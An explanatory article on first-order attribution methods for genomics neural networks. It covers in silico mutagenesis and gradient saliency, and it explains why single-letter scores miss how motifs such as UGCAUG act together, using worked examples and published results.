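# What first-order attribution methods measure, and why they miss extended patterns

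## What is a first-order attribution?

A first-order attribution is a score for how much a neural network's output depends on one element of its input, such as a single letter of a DNA sequence or a single pixel of an image, while the rest of the input stays the same. Researchers score every element and draw the scores as a map to try to see what the network responds to. Several of the methods come from work on other kinds of data, such as saliency maps, which began with image classifiers. Genomics researchers, whose networks take DNA or RNA as input, adopted these methods and call them first-order in this sense. Biologists usually look on these maps for short runs of letters that act together, and it is doubtful how well scores for single letters can measure what a run does.

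### From a sequence to a prediction

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides and written A, C, G and T. RNA, the working copy that a cell makes of a stretch of DNA, has U in place of T. Proteins attach to parts of both chains, called binding sites, and switch genes on or off or change how the cell processes the RNA. Laboratories can measure this activity for many thousands of sequences at once, and a network trained on the measurements can then predict the activity of a new sequence. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, call these networks sequence-to-function models and treat a successful one as a virtual assay, an experiment run on a computer. One of the largest, AlphaGenome from Google DeepMind, takes about a million letters of DNA and predicts 5,930 tracks of human measurements, according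 to *Multi-layered functional genomics prioritizes candidate effectors and regulatory mechanisms of ankylosing spondylitis*.

A smaller model makes the mechanics easier to follow. Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021), in *Global importance analysis*, trained a network named ResidualBind to predict how strongly a protein binds a short RNA. Their data came from RNAcompete, a set of 244 laboratory experiments on 207 RNA-binding proteins, with around 241,000 different RNAs of 38 to 41 letters. Each RNA's binding score is the logarithm of the ratio of the amount the protein pulled out of the mixture to the amount that went in. They trained a separate copy of ResidualBind for each experiment, which takes one RNA and outputs one number, the predicted score. For the protein RBFOX1, the predictions correlated at 0.83 with the measured scores of RNAs not used in training.

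A network computes with numbers, so the letters are usually converted by one-hot encoding. *Deep Learning for Deciphering the Plant Cis-Regulatory Code* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this turns each nucleotide into a vector of four binary digits. With the order A, C, G, U, the letter C becomes 0, 1, 0, 0. Numbering the letters from 1 to 4 would take less space, but it would put G between C and U on a scale, which has no chemical meaning. A 41-letter RNA therefore enters ResidualBind as a 4 by 41 table of 164 entries, with a single 1 in each column. Swapping one letter for another moves the 1 within its column, which changes two entries.

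### Motifs and maps

Proteins recognise short runs of letters called motifs. *Linking hierarchical classification of transcription factors by the structure of their DNA-binding* defines a motif as the set of similar sites that one protein binds, and gives the usual length as 6 to 20 letters. One of the best-studied motifs is UGCAUG, which the protein RBFOX1 binds. RBFOX1 belongs to a family of proteins that regulate splicing, mainly in nerve and muscle. In splicing, a cell cuts an RNA and joins selected pieces.

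Long before neural networks, biologists described motifs with a position weight matrix, which assigns a weight to each of the four letters at each position. A candidate site's score is the sum of the weights of its letters. This assumes that each position contributes independently of the letters at the others. People make the same assumption, less explicitly, when they interpret attribution maps.

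An attribution map scores each letter of one sequence by how much it matters to the model's output. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, note that such maps often reveal motifs biologists already know, which is a large part of their appeal. The maps are usually drawn as sequence logos, which are rows of letters of varying height. Schneider and Stephens introduced logos in 1990 to summarise sets of aligned sequences, and Tareen and Kinney (2019), in *Logomaker*, describe how the format later spread to other data, including neural network importance scores. Using the same format can mislead readers, because a tall letter in an ordinary logo of aligned binding sites is one that recurs in most of them, while a tall letter in an attribution logo is one to which the model's output is sensitive in that particular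 sequence.

Some logos also discard the sign of each change in output, which the full table of changes keeps. Koo and colleagues changed each letter to each of its three alternatives, recorded the three changes in output, and set the height of the original letter to the length of the resulting vector (the square root of the sum of squares). If the three changes at a position were −3, −2 and −1, the height would be √14, about 3.7. Changes of +3, +2 and +1 would give the same height, although the original letter helps binding in the first case and hinders it in the second.

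### The definition and its origin

Koo and colleagues define first-order attribution methods as those that identify "the independent importance of single nucleotide variants in a given sequence". They add that these methods do not give the effect size of extended patterns such as motifs. A single nucleotide variant is a change to one letter of the sequence. "Independent" means that the method assesses each change with every other letter at its original value, and "in a given sequence" means that the resulting attribution map applies only to that sequence.

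The order of an attribution is the number of inputs that vary together, much as in a Taylor series, where first-order terms involve one variable each and second-order terms involve pairs. Koo, Anand and colleagues used these terms in *Inferring Sequence-Structure Preferences of RNA-Binding Proteins with Convolutional Residual Networks* (2018), where they examined an early version of ResidualBind with "1st-order and 2nd-order in silico mutagenesis". In silico mutagenesis means replacing letters of a sequence on the computer and recording how the prediction changes. Koo, Ploenzke and colleagues wrote in the preprint abstract of their 2021 paper that first-order methods "only quantify the independent importance" of single-letter variants. Nagai and colleagues, reviewing the field in 2026, still describe attribution logos as a first-order view that cannot capture cooperation between motifs or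 the effects of spacing and context.

The scope of the term is less settled. Koo and colleagues include in silico mutagenesis and gradient saliency, which uses the slope of the output with respect to each input entry, but also methods such as integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which measure contributions against a neutral reference input. In the stricter sense, a first-order method changes or differentiates one input at a time at the sequence under study, as mutagenesis and gradient saliency do. The reference-based methods track the output over a larger change in the input, and whether they avoid the limitation needs a separate argument.

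### Three questions about UGCAUG

Suppose that a 41-letter RNA contains one copy of the motif UGCAUG and that the model gives this RNA a high binding score. A biologist may want to know any of three different quantities: the effect of one letter of the motif, the effect of the whole motif in this RNA, or the effect of the motif in general.

The single-letter effect is the change in score when one letter changes. If *f* is the model and *x* the RNA, then replacing the C with an A has the effect *f*(*x* with UGAAUG) − *f*(*x*). Each letter has three alternatives, so the motif alone has 18 single-letter effects and the whole RNA has 123. These effects can differ greatly within one motif, as laboratory measurements of RBFOX proteins show. In *Two distinct binding modes provide the RNA-binding protein RbFox with extraordinary sequence*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured the protein concentration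 needed to occupy half of the RNA. It was 1.6 nanomolar for UGCAUGU and above 17 micromolar for UGAAUGU, so replacing the C weakened binding more than ten-thousandfold. Replacing the first U had a far smaller effect in *Nucleotide-amino acid π-stacking interactions initiate photo cross-linking in RNA-protein complexes*, where the binding constant rose only from 4.1 to between 21 and 25 nanomolar.

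Sometimes the effect of a single letter is all one needs. A geneticist studying a patient's variant, for example, needs to know what changing that one letter does. The work on ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, used AlphaGenome this way, comparing its predictions for the reference and alternative versions of five candidate variants. The researchers did not have to decide whether any letter belonged to a motif.

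The removal effect is the change in score when we replace all six letters of UGCAUG at once and leave the rest of this RNA unchanged. The choice of replacement matters because some of the 4,096 six-letter words are weak binding sites themselves. Koo and colleagues suggest averaging over random replacements, so that an accidental pattern in one of them doesn't determine the result. This gives a single number for the whole motif in this RNA, which none of the 18 single-letter effects measures.

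The average effect of UGCAUG is the mean change in score when one inserts it into many random RNAs. Koo and colleagues call this the motif's global importance. Nagai and colleagues point out that inserting a feature into randomised sequences tests whether it is sufficient, while removing it tests whether it is necessary.

People most easily confuse these quantities when they add up the letter scores across a motif and treat the total as the motif's importance. Koo and colleagues object that the sum assumes an additive model, in which each letter contributes the same amount whatever its neighbours are. They concede that if the network has learned additive contributions within the motif, measuring the whole motif will give much the same answer. The objection therefore matters only where letters interact, as they evidently do for RBFOX. Ye and colleagues measured the protein's affinity for all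 16,384 seven-letter RNAs and fitted a position weight matrix to the values for the five-letter words inside them. This additive model accounted for 75% of the variance, but one word, GCAUG, the core of the motif, fell far off the line. Adding a term for every pair of letters raised the figure to 90%, but GCAUG was still an outlier. This is evidence about the protein, and a network that predicts its binding may have learned something simpler, but to predict binding accurately it would need to have learned an interaction of this kind.

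### Local and global explanation

Koo and Ploenzke (2019), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Beyond Attribution Methods*, call an explanation local if it concerns one sequence and global if it concerns a population of sequences. They link this distinction to causal inference, where an individual causal effect is the effect of intervening on one case and an average causal effect is the mean over many cases. An attribution map is a collection of individual effects, one for each letter of one sequence.

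"First-order" and "local" describe separate limitations. The removal effect is local but concerns a whole pattern, while a single-letter effect can be global. Koo and colleagues inserted UGCAUG into synthetic RNAs, altered the motif one letter at a time, and averaged the effect of each alteration over all the backgrounds. Each average was still the effect of a single letter, but it no longer depended on any one RNA. The averages correlated significantly with laboratory measurements of how the same alterations change RBFOX1's binding.

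Local and global answers differ because a motif's effect depends on its context, and in RNA this dependence is strong. RNA-binding proteins bind only about 15% to 40% of their motif occurrences in living cells, according to *RNA Sequence Context Effects Measured In Vitro Predict In Vivo Protein Binding*. Its experiments with 12,000 mouse RNAs and two proteins, one of them RBFOX1's close relative RBFOX2, traced the difference between bound and unbound occurrences mainly to folding. RNA pairs with itself, and a motif inside a paired stretch is hard for a protein to reach. In a model that has learned this, removing UGCAUG will have a large effect in an open stretch and a small one in a folded stretch, and the average may not match either.

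An average can hide an effect that is strong in every individual case. *Nonsense-mediated mRNA decay and associated splicing patterns in neurodevelopmental disorders* reports that RBFOX proteins promote the inclusion of an exon (a piece that can stay in the final RNA) when they bind in the intron after it, and promote its skipping when they bind in the exon itself or in the intron before it. If a model that predicts exon inclusion had learned this rule, and we inserted the RBFOX motif UGCAUG at random positions, the gains and losses could largely cancel, and the motif would look unimportant on average. A global average therefore can't replace local attributions, and which one to use depends on the question.

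### What it means to miss a motif

A first-order map can miss a motif in two ways. In the milder case, the map shows the motif but gives the wrong effect for it, or no usable figure. Koo and colleagues found this with VTS1, a protein that binds the motif GCUGG when it sits in the loop of a hairpin, a stretch of RNA folded back on itself. The motif stood out on the maps of RNAs with both high and low binding scores, although it was in the loop of the high-scoring RNAs and in the paired stem of the low-scoring ones. The network, ResidualBind, predicted both kinds accurately, so it could tell them apart. Someone who only looked for the motif on the maps would have learned little about which RNAs the protein binds.

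In the more serious case, the motif is missing from the map or too obscured by noise to recognize. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) describes a standard convolutional network trained on the binding of the proteins TAL and GATA. The network was nearly perfectly accurate on test data, but for the same five sequences, in silico mutagenesis, integrated gradients and a variant of DeepLIFT all gave unreliable, noisy importance scores for the true motifs. A motif can also disappear without any noise. If an RNA has two copies of UGCAUG and either copy alone is enough to keep the output at its maximum, changing one letter in one copy doesn't change the output, so neither copy stands out on the map.

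A motif can be absent from an attribution map even when the method has missed nothing. Koo and colleagues show an RNA with a high predicted score for RBFOX1 whose best match to the motif UGCAUG has two wrong letters. Its map contains no clean copy of the motif because the RNA contains none, and the score comes from several weaker sites. A method also misses nothing if the network never learned the motif, because an attribution describes the model. Zhao and colleagues likewise note that attribution represents a model's sensitivity and cannot by itself establish that a protein binds. In practice, these cases are hard to distinguish from a real miss. Koo and Ploenzke warn that a noisy map may be an artefact of the attribution method or a sign that the network has learned a poor representation, and one cannot tell which from the map alone.

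## What does in silico mutagenesis measure?

In silico mutagenesis involves nothing but predictions and subtractions, which makes it the easiest attribution method to check. To apply it to a sequence *x* of *L* letters, one first runs the network on *x* and keeps the prediction, *f*(*x*). Next one makes every sequence that differs from *x* in exactly one letter. Each position has three alternative letters, so there are 3*L* of these mutants. The network predicts an output for each mutant, and subtracting the original prediction gives the score for putting letter *b* at position *i*:

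Δ(*i*, *b*) = *f*(*x* with *b* at position *i*) − *f*(*x*)

Koo and colleagues arrange the scores as a map with four rows, one per letter, and *L* columns. In each column, the entry for the letter already present is zero, because replacing a letter with itself changes nothing. The procedure uses only the network's inputs and outputs. Schreiber, Nair and colleagues (2021) note in *Accelerating in-silico saturation mutagenesis using compressed sensing* that the model need not be differentiable.

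The table below gives the scores for the four-letter RNA UGCA under an invented model that predicts 6 for the original sequence. Replacing the G with an A lowers the prediction to 3, so that change scores −3. Each of the last four columns uses a different method to reduce the scores at each position to a single number.

| Position | to A | to C | to G | to U | Largest drop | Largest gain | Mean, sign reversed | Vector length |
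|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (U) | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 (G) | −3 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 3 (C) | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 4 (A) | 0 | +2 | −3 | +1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3.7 |

### From three scores to one

A sequence logo shows one height per position, and researchers have not settled on a single way to reduce the three mutation scores to one. The network in *Basset* (Kelley, Snoek and Rinn, 2016) takes 600 letters of DNA and predicts whether the stretch is accessible, meaning open to proteins, in each of 164 cell types. *Basset* keeps two scores for each position: the loss score is the largest decrease in the prediction that any of the three mutations causes, and the gain score is the largest increase. A high loss score usually marks a letter of an existing motif, while a high gain score marks a position where one mutation would create a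 new motif.

Other groups average over the possible letters at each position. *Predicting gene expression using millions of yeast promoters reveals cis-regulatory logic* reports mutating 80 positions of each promoter (the DNA at the start of a gene that controls its activity), giving 240 mutants per sequence. It scores each letter by the mean effect of its three replacements with the sign reversed, so a positive score means that the letter raises expression. *Decoding exon inclusion in the human brain reveals more divergent splicing mechanisms* instead subtracts the mean prediction over all four letters from the prediction for each one. For the original letter, the result is always three quarters of the sign-reversed mean, so the two maps differ only in scale.

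The choice of summary can change which letter a reader notices. The A at position 4 in the table is the tallest letter if height means vector length, the summary that Koo and colleagues used. If height means the average, the A disappears because the gains and losses from replacing it cancel. The average also gives the U and the G equal heights, although the worst replacement for the G lowers the prediction three times as much as any replacement for the U.

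Whether a map should include gain scores depends on its purpose. Kelley and colleagues compared their scores with PhyloP, which measures how well evolution has conserved each letter of the genome. The correlation was 0.188 for loss scores alone and 0.221 for loss and gain scores together. Both correlations are low, but the increase suggests that evolution also acts against some mutations that would create a motif. Loss scores are better for finding the motifs already present in a sequence.

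Some maps plot something other than the change in the prediction. *A deep learning approach to identify gene targets of a therapeutic* describes a splicing model for which the researchers recorded the largest change in the model's loss. Loss here means the error that training minimises, not Basset's loss score. A tall letter is one whose replacement changes how well the prediction fits the known answer. The researchers also drew every letter with a minimum height, as Kelley and colleagues did, so a visible letter can have no effect.

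If a network has many outputs, the changes in them must be further reduced to one number. According to Schreiber and colleagues, the simplest option is the Euclidean distance between the original and mutant predictions over all outputs. This discards which outputs changed and in which direction, and either can be important. *Promoter mutagenesis and a massively parallel reporter screen of the MAPT locus* reports laboratory experiments in which changing one C to a G raised the activity of the DNA in neurons and slightly lowered it in a kidney cell line. A distance would combine two such effects into one positive number.

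### The laboratory experiment behind the name

In silico mutagenesis imitates saturation mutagenesis, a laboratory method in which biologists make every possible single-letter change to a stretch of DNA and measure what each one does. In *Saturation mutagenesis of twenty disease-associated regulatory elements at single base-pair resolution* (2019), Kircher, Xiong and colleagues did this for 21 promoters and enhancers (enhancers are stretches of DNA that raise a gene's activity, often from a distance). They copied each element with an error-prone enzyme, attached the copies to a reporter gene, put them into cells and measured how much RNA each copy produced. This gave them measurements for 31,243 changes, including some deletions.

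About 15% of the changes had a significant effect. Of these, 63% lowered expression, by a median of 24%, and the rest raised it, by a median of 20%. Only 642 changes, about 2% of the total, altered expression at least twofold. If a network has learned these elements well, its mutagenesis maps should be nearly flat in most places, and a substantial minority of the changes that do have an effect should raise predicted expression.

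In the laboratory version, Kircher and colleagues aimed for less than one error per 100 letters, but their elements were 187 to 601 letters long, so many copies carried several changes. *Multi-scale dissection, compaction and derivatization of mammalian developmental enhancers* reports an average of 2.3 mutations per copy in a similar experiment. Kircher and colleagues separated the effects with a linear regression, which assumes that the effects of changes in the same copy add up. The computer version needs no regression because every mutant differs from the original in exactly one letter.

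Researchers have used in silico mutagenesis since the first deep networks for DNA and RNA. *Deep mendelian randomization* lists DeepBind and DeepSEA, both from 2015, among the models whose learned patterns were examined this way. DeepBind predicts where proteins bind, and DeepSEA predicts 919 kinds of measurement, including protein binding and accessibility, from 1,000 letters of DNA. *Deep learning approaches for non-coding genetic variant effect prediction*, a review by Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), lists the same analysis for Basenji in 2018 and for Enformer in 2021, whose input is about 196,000 letters long. The networks have changed a great deal, but the procedure has stayed the same because it requires only a prediction.

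### An exact answer about one change

Each score is a finite difference, the exact change in the model's prediction when one letter of the sequence is replaced. In *fastISM*, Nair, Shrikumar and Kundaje argue that mutagenesis faithfully represents the model's response to mutations at individual positions, whereas many other attribution methods are heuristic. Researchers therefore prefer it for genetic variants and use it as a benchmark for other methods. Koo and Ploenzke call it the "gold standard" for explaining single sequences in genomics.

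One variant that Kelley and colleagues scored this way, rs4409785, is statistically linked to the skin disease vitiligo and to rheumatoid arthritis. Most people have a T at this position and some have a C. Changing the T to a C raised Basset's predicted probability of accessibility in embryonic stem cells from 0.8% to 73.24%, because the C completes a binding site for the protein CTCF. Laboratory data supported the prediction. Of 88 experiments on CTCF binding in different cell types, 11 found significant binding at the site, and the DNA in all 11 carried the C.

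Even an exact difference depends on the scale of the output. DeepSEA's measure of a variant's effect, as Wang and colleagues give it, is the difference between the log odds of the two predictions:

effect = log₂(*P*₀ / (1 − *P*₀)) − log₂(*P*₁ / (1 − *P*₁))

Here *P*₀ is the predicted probability for the original sequence and *P*₁ the one for the mutant, so a mutation that raises the probability gets a negative score. On this scale, rs4409785 scores about −8.4. A rise from 0.1% to 1% scores about −3.3 and a rise from 50% to 60% scores about −0.6, even though the second rise is eleven times as large in probability. Two groups could run the same mutants through the same network and rank the letters differently if one subtracts probabilities and the other subtracts log odds.

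Koo and Ploenzke give a formula for the individual causal effect (ICE). For the *i*th feature of an input *x* and a chosen value *α*, it is

ICE = *y*(*x* with do(*xᵢ* = *α*)) − *y*(*x*)

where *y* is the network's output. The "do" means that the experimenter sets the feature to *α* and leaves everything else alone, instead of looking for sequences that already have that value. If the feature is a position and *α* a letter, this is the mutagenesis score. In medicine nobody can observe an individual effect directly, because the same patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. A network can process both versions of a sequence, so here the individual effect takes only one subtraction.

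The effect in this formula is a change in the network's prediction. If the network has learned a technical bias of the experiment that produced its training data, mutagenesis measures the effect of that bias as exactly as it measures the effect of a binding site.

The score is also exact only for the trained network used to calculate it. Networks with the same design and training data can learn different weights and so produce different scores for the same letter. The brain-splicing study averaged predictions over five training runs before calculating scores. The work on Mendelian randomization, which treats mutagenesis scores as estimates of variant effects, used an ensemble of networks to estimate each score's uncertainty.

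### What "independent" means

Mutagenesis changes one letter at a time, but each score still depends on the other letters, because both predictions in the subtraction use the whole sequence. This is easy to miss because the definition of a first-order method uses the word "independent".

A mutation's effect is independent of the rest of the sequence only in an additive model, such as a position weight matrix. In that case, changing position *i* to *b* changes the output by *w*ᵢ(*b*) − *w*ᵢ(*xᵢ*), the difference between two weights. Suppose instead that a model outputs 1 if a U is followed directly by a G, and 0 otherwise. Replacing the U in the sequence UG lowers the output from 1 to 0, while replacing the U in UC leaves it at 0. The U is at the same position in both sequences, but its score differs because its neighbour is different.

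Trained networks also behave this way. Kelley and colleagues inserted the binding site of a group of proteins called AP-1, TGASTCA (where S stands for C or G), into the middle of random sequences and recorded Basset's predictions for mammary fibroblasts. The average prediction was 0.49 when the motif had favourable letters on either side, 0.25 when a T came directly before it, and 0.10 when an A also came directly after it. A predicted probability cannot fall below zero, so a mutation inside the motif can lower the prediction by at most 0.10 on average in the last setting, compared with at most 0.49 when the neighbouring letters are favourable.

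Letters beyond the adjacent ones also matter. Kelley and colleagues found that about 100 letters on the flanks affected the prediction. Long runs of A and T lowered it, and a second, weaker AP-1 site nearby raised it. This information helped Basset predict accessibility. Among test sequences with the AP-1 motif near the centre, Basset separated accessible from inaccessible ones with an average AUC of 0.86. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random accessible sequence above a random inaccessible one. A model that used only the presence of the motif would have scored 0.5, the same as guessing.

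This is why Koo and colleagues warn that the scores are often meaningful only within one sequence. It is reasonable to compare two letters on one map, since both scores start from the same original prediction, but comparing the heights of a G on two different maps is riskier, even if both are at the same position in the same motif. The taller G may just have a more favourable surrounding sequence, and a letter with almost no height may belong to a working site whose loss another site would mask (buffering).

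### The cost and how to reduce it

A sequence of 200 letters has 600 mutants, so a full map takes 601 predictions, which is quick for a small network. Enformer's input is about 196,000 letters long, so a full map would take almost 600,000 predictions, each on a sequence of that length. Doubling the length doubles the number of mutants, and in a convolutional network it also doubles the time per prediction, so the total work grows with the square of the length. Changing two letters at a time would take far more predictions, since the 200-letter sequence has 179,100 double mutants.

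Most of this computation is redundant. In a convolutional layer, small pattern detectors called filters slide along the sequence, and each output value depends only on the letters under the filter. Nair and colleagues considered a network like Basset with an input of 1,000 letters and first-layer filters 19 letters wide. One mutation can change that layer's output at only 19 of the 1,000 positions, yet the standard procedure recalculates all of them for every mutant. Their program, fastISM, stores the values for the original sequence and recalculates only those the mutation can change. The affected region widens from layer to layer, but in this network the number of operations per mutant still falls from about 271 million to 15.5 million.

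The measured speed-ups were somewhat smaller than this 17-fold reduction. For 100 sequences of 1,000 letters, fastISM took 2.7 seconds, compared with 27.4 seconds for the standard procedure, a 10.1-fold speed-up. For sequences of 2,000 letters, the speed-up was 15.4-fold. For BPNet, a network that predicts protein binding at every position, the speed-ups were only 1.6-fold and 2.1-fold at the two lengths. BPNet's filters have gaps, which let a single mutation affect a large part of the later layers.

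BPNet also shows that mutagenesis can be faster than methods that work backwards from the output. One prediction gives a mutation's effect on all outputs, whereas those methods need a separate run for each output. For BPNet's 1,001 outputs on 1,000-letter sequences, integrated gradients took about 150 times as long as fastISM and far longer than standard mutagenesis.

Yuzu, a program by Schreiber and colleagues, reduces the work with compressed sensing, a way of recovering many mostly-zero values from a few mixed measurements. Pooled medical testing is an example, in which a laboratory tests mixtures of samples from many people and works out from the pattern of results who is ill. Yuzu starts with the differences between each mutant and the original, which are zero nearly everywhere. Before a convolutional layer, it mixes these differences into a few probes using random weights. It then runs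 the layer on the probes and recovers the separate output differences by linear regression. This works because a convolution is linear, so the output for a mixture is the same mixture of the separate outputs. For other layers, which are often not linear, Yuzu adds the original values back, applies the layer and subtracts the original's output.

The number of probes depends on how far a mutation's influence reaches, not on sequence length, so Yuzu's advantage over the standard procedure grows with longer sequences. On single convolutional layers with 64 filters, Yuzu was up to 247 times faster. Filter width mattered more, with speed-ups of 1,487-fold for filters one letter wide and 95-fold for filters 21 letters wide. Yuzu was more than ten times faster on several complete networks. It most clearly outperformed fastISM on small batches of sequences, where fastISM can be slower than the standard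 procedure. With the largest batches, the two were about equally fast on Basset and BPNet.

Neither program changes what mutagenesis measures. fastISM skips only values that the mutation could not have changed, and Yuzu's scores correlated almost perfectly with the standard ones once it used 5% to 10% more probes than the minimum. Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024), in *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments*, save more time by estimating the scores from the network's gradient, but the resulting scores are approximate.

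## What does gradient saliency measure, and when does it agree with mutagenesis?

Gradient saliency replaces the many predictions of mutagenesis with one calculation of slopes. For every entry of the one-hot table it gives the partial derivative of the output, which is the rate at which the output changes when that entry moves very slightly and all the others stay still. For a model *f* and a sequence *x*, the gradient at position *i* and letter *b* is

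*G*(*i*, *b*) = ∂*f* / ∂*x*(*i*, *b*)

calculated at *x* itself. A sequence of *L* letters has 4*L* of these values. No real sequence can change very slightly, because each entry is either 0 or 1, and a table with 0.99 of a G and 0.01 of an A describes no molecule. The network accepts such a table anyway, since it can do its arithmetic on any numbers. But its slope at a real sequence need not predict what happens after a full swap of letters, and networks differ a great deal in how well it does.

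### The saliency map and gradient × input

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, explained saliency maps using a linear classifier, which scores an image as a weighted sum of its pixels plus a constant. The size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters to the score. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image it can be approximated by a linear function whose weights are the partial derivatives of the score. Their saliency map plots the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel, or the largest absolute value across the channels if the image is in colour. They interpreted a high value as meaning that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot.

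An absolute value doesn't show whether a letter raises or lowers the output, so genomics researchers often use gradient × input, which multiplies each derivative by its input entry. With one-hot input, this gives each position one number, the signed gradient at the letter present.

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) explains gradient × input as an estimate of how much the output would change if an input entry were set to zero. This estimate has a clear meaning for an image of a white digit on black, where zero is the background. For DNA, setting the entry to zero leaves a position with no letter, which no experiment can produce and which does not appear in the network's training data.

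### One backward pass

The gradient takes little compute because the chain rule lets a program work from the output back to the input, reusing each intermediate result. For example, suppose a tiny network adds 2 if the first letter is U and 3 if the second is G, subtracts 1, and passes the sum through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network's final output is half of the ReLU's output. For the sequence UG, the sum is 4, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the final output is 2.

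Going backwards, the output changes by 0.5 for each unit of change in the ReLU's output. The ReLU is on, so it multiplies this by 1. If the sum had been negative, it would have multiplied it by 0. Multiplying by the two weights gives a gradient of 1 for the U and 1.5 for the G. Mutagenesis gives the same values, since replacing the U lowers the output from 2 to 1 and replacing the G lowers it from 2 to 0.5. The two methods match here because the ReLU stays on after either replacement, so the network behaves as a linear function.

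In a large network, the same procedure passes through every layer once and produces all 4*L* derivatives together. The time saved over mutagenesis grows with sequence length. Sasse and colleagues timed both methods on ten sequences at each of several lengths. At 251 letters, mutagenesis took 3.29 seconds and the gradient 0.13. At 20,000 letters, mutagenesis took 6,127 seconds and the gradient 0.75. The advantage can disappear for networks with many outputs, as it did for BPNet.

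### The link between the two methods

A first-order Taylor approximation estimates a function's value at a nearby point from its value and slopes at the current one. For a sequence *x* and a mutant *x′*, it is

*f*(*x′*) ≈ *f*(*x*) + Σ *G*(*j*, *c*) · [*x′*(*j*, *c*) − *x*(*j*, *c*)]

where the sum runs over all positions *j* and letters *c*. If the mutant has the letter *b* at position *i* where the original has *a*, nearly every term is zero. The entry for *b* goes from 0 to 1 and the entry for *a* goes from 1 to 0, which leaves

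Δ(*i*, *b*) ≈ *G*(*i*, *b*) − *G*(*i*, *a*)

The estimated effect of a swap is the gradient at the new letter minus the gradient at the current one. Sasse and colleagues derived the formula in this form and called it Taylor-approximated mutagenesis.

Suppose a position holds a G and the gradients there are 0.5 for A, 1.0 for C, 2.5 for G and 0 for U. The formula predicts that replacing the G will change the output by −2 for an A, −1.5 for a C and −2.5 for a U. Gradient × input gives the G a score of 2.5, which matches the predicted loss only for the U, because U's gradient is zero. In general, gradient × input leaves out what the replacement letter would contribute.

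The formula is exact if the output changes linearly as the input shifts gradually from one letter to the other. Any curvature adds an error that depends on second and higher derivatives.

### A letter that saturates the output

Many classifiers end in a sigmoid, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns a sum *z* into a probability. Suppose *z* is 4, all of it contributed by one letter, and any other letter at that position would contribute 0. The predicted probability is σ(4) = 0.982. Replacing the letter lowers *z* to 0 and the probability to 0.5, so mutagenesis measures a drop of 0.482.

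The slope of the sigmoid is σ(*z*)(1 − σ(*z*)), which at *z* = 4 is 0.982 × 0.018, or about 0.0177. The letter's weight is 4, so its gradient is about 0.07, as is its gradient × input score. The Taylor formula gives the same figure for each swap, because the gradients of the other letters are zero. The true effect is almost seven times as large. The next table repeats the calculation for letters that supply more or less of *z*.

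| Units supplied by the letter | Drop when it is replaced | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.003 |

Mutating a stronger letter causes a larger drop, but beyond a certain strength the letter's gradient shrinks towards zero. Someone comparing gradients between two sequences could easily conclude that the letter supplying 8 units has no effect.

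Gradient × input can also overestimate the drop. If a letter contributes 4 units and the rest of the sequence contributes −4, then *z* is 0 and the sigmoid has its steepest slope, 0.25. Gradient × input is then 1.0, but a probability of 0.5 cannot fall by that much. The true drop is again 0.482.

A simple remedy for a final sigmoid is to take the gradient of *z* itself. In all of these cases *z* is linear in the letter, so gradient × input gives the correct contribution to *z*. Shrikumar and colleagues computed their gradients this way in 2016, and Simonyan and colleagues likewise used image scores from before the layer that converts them to probabilities. The remedy doesn't correct for curves and ceilings inside the network. Mutagenesis also fails when several letters reach one of these ceilings together.

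### How well the approximation did in tests

Sasse and colleagues tested the formula on variants of AI-TAC, a convolutional network that predicts the accessibility of a 251-letter stretch of mouse DNA in 81 types of immune cell. They trained it on about 286,000 accessible regions, then calculated full mutagenesis and gradient maps for 9,158 regions of a held-out chromosome. Across all regions and cell types, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.7, and 87% of the maps reached at least 0.6. The raw gradient, without subtracting the value at the present letter, consistently agreed less well with mutagenesis. AI-TAC predicts a logarithm of accessibility, which is not capped at 1, so a final sigmoid cannot explain the remaining disagreement.

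A correlation of 0.7 means the gradient accounts for about half of the variance in the mutagenesis scores. Sasse and colleagues argue that this is good enough because retraining the same network from different random weights changed the scores more. Mutagenesis maps from two separately trained copies correlated at only 0.58, and gradient maps at 0.52. Their argument is fair if the aim is to learn about biology from a single trained network, since the choice of network adds more error than the gradient does, but it is weaker if the aim is to find out what one particular network computes.

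Gradient saliency also agrees poorly with mutagenesis for some models. Valencia and Hendrix (2023), in *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture*, made a similar comparison using networks that predict whether an RNA codes for a protein. One version learned only to classify, while another also learned to write out the start of the protein. The second was more accurate, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect) of 0.961 against 0.911. Its mutagenesis maps were also more reproducible, with a median correlation between retrained copies of 0.857 against 0.526. Yet gradients approximated those maps poorly, and variation between retrained copies does not explain why. The best gradient method they tried on the more accurate network agreed with mutagenesis substantially less than the worst method did on the plain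 classifier. Valencia and Hendrix suggest that making a model more complex may make its gradients less faithful, and they advise checking gradient scores against direct mutation.

AI-TAC's training runs fit this suggestion. Agreement between gradient and mutagenesis peaked at 0.85 after seven passes through the training data, when accuracy on the held-out regions was still rising. By the eleventh pass, when accuracy was highest, agreement had fallen to 0.71. Networks trained on a small fraction of the data also had higher agreement and lower accuracy. Sasse and colleagues think that a network first learns roughly additive effects of letters, which a straight line can approximate, and later learns interactions, which it can't, but they did not test this directly. Lower accuracy did not always come with higher agreement, though. A version of AI-TAC with a single convolutional layer predicted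 slightly worse than the main one but had the same average agreement of 0.7.

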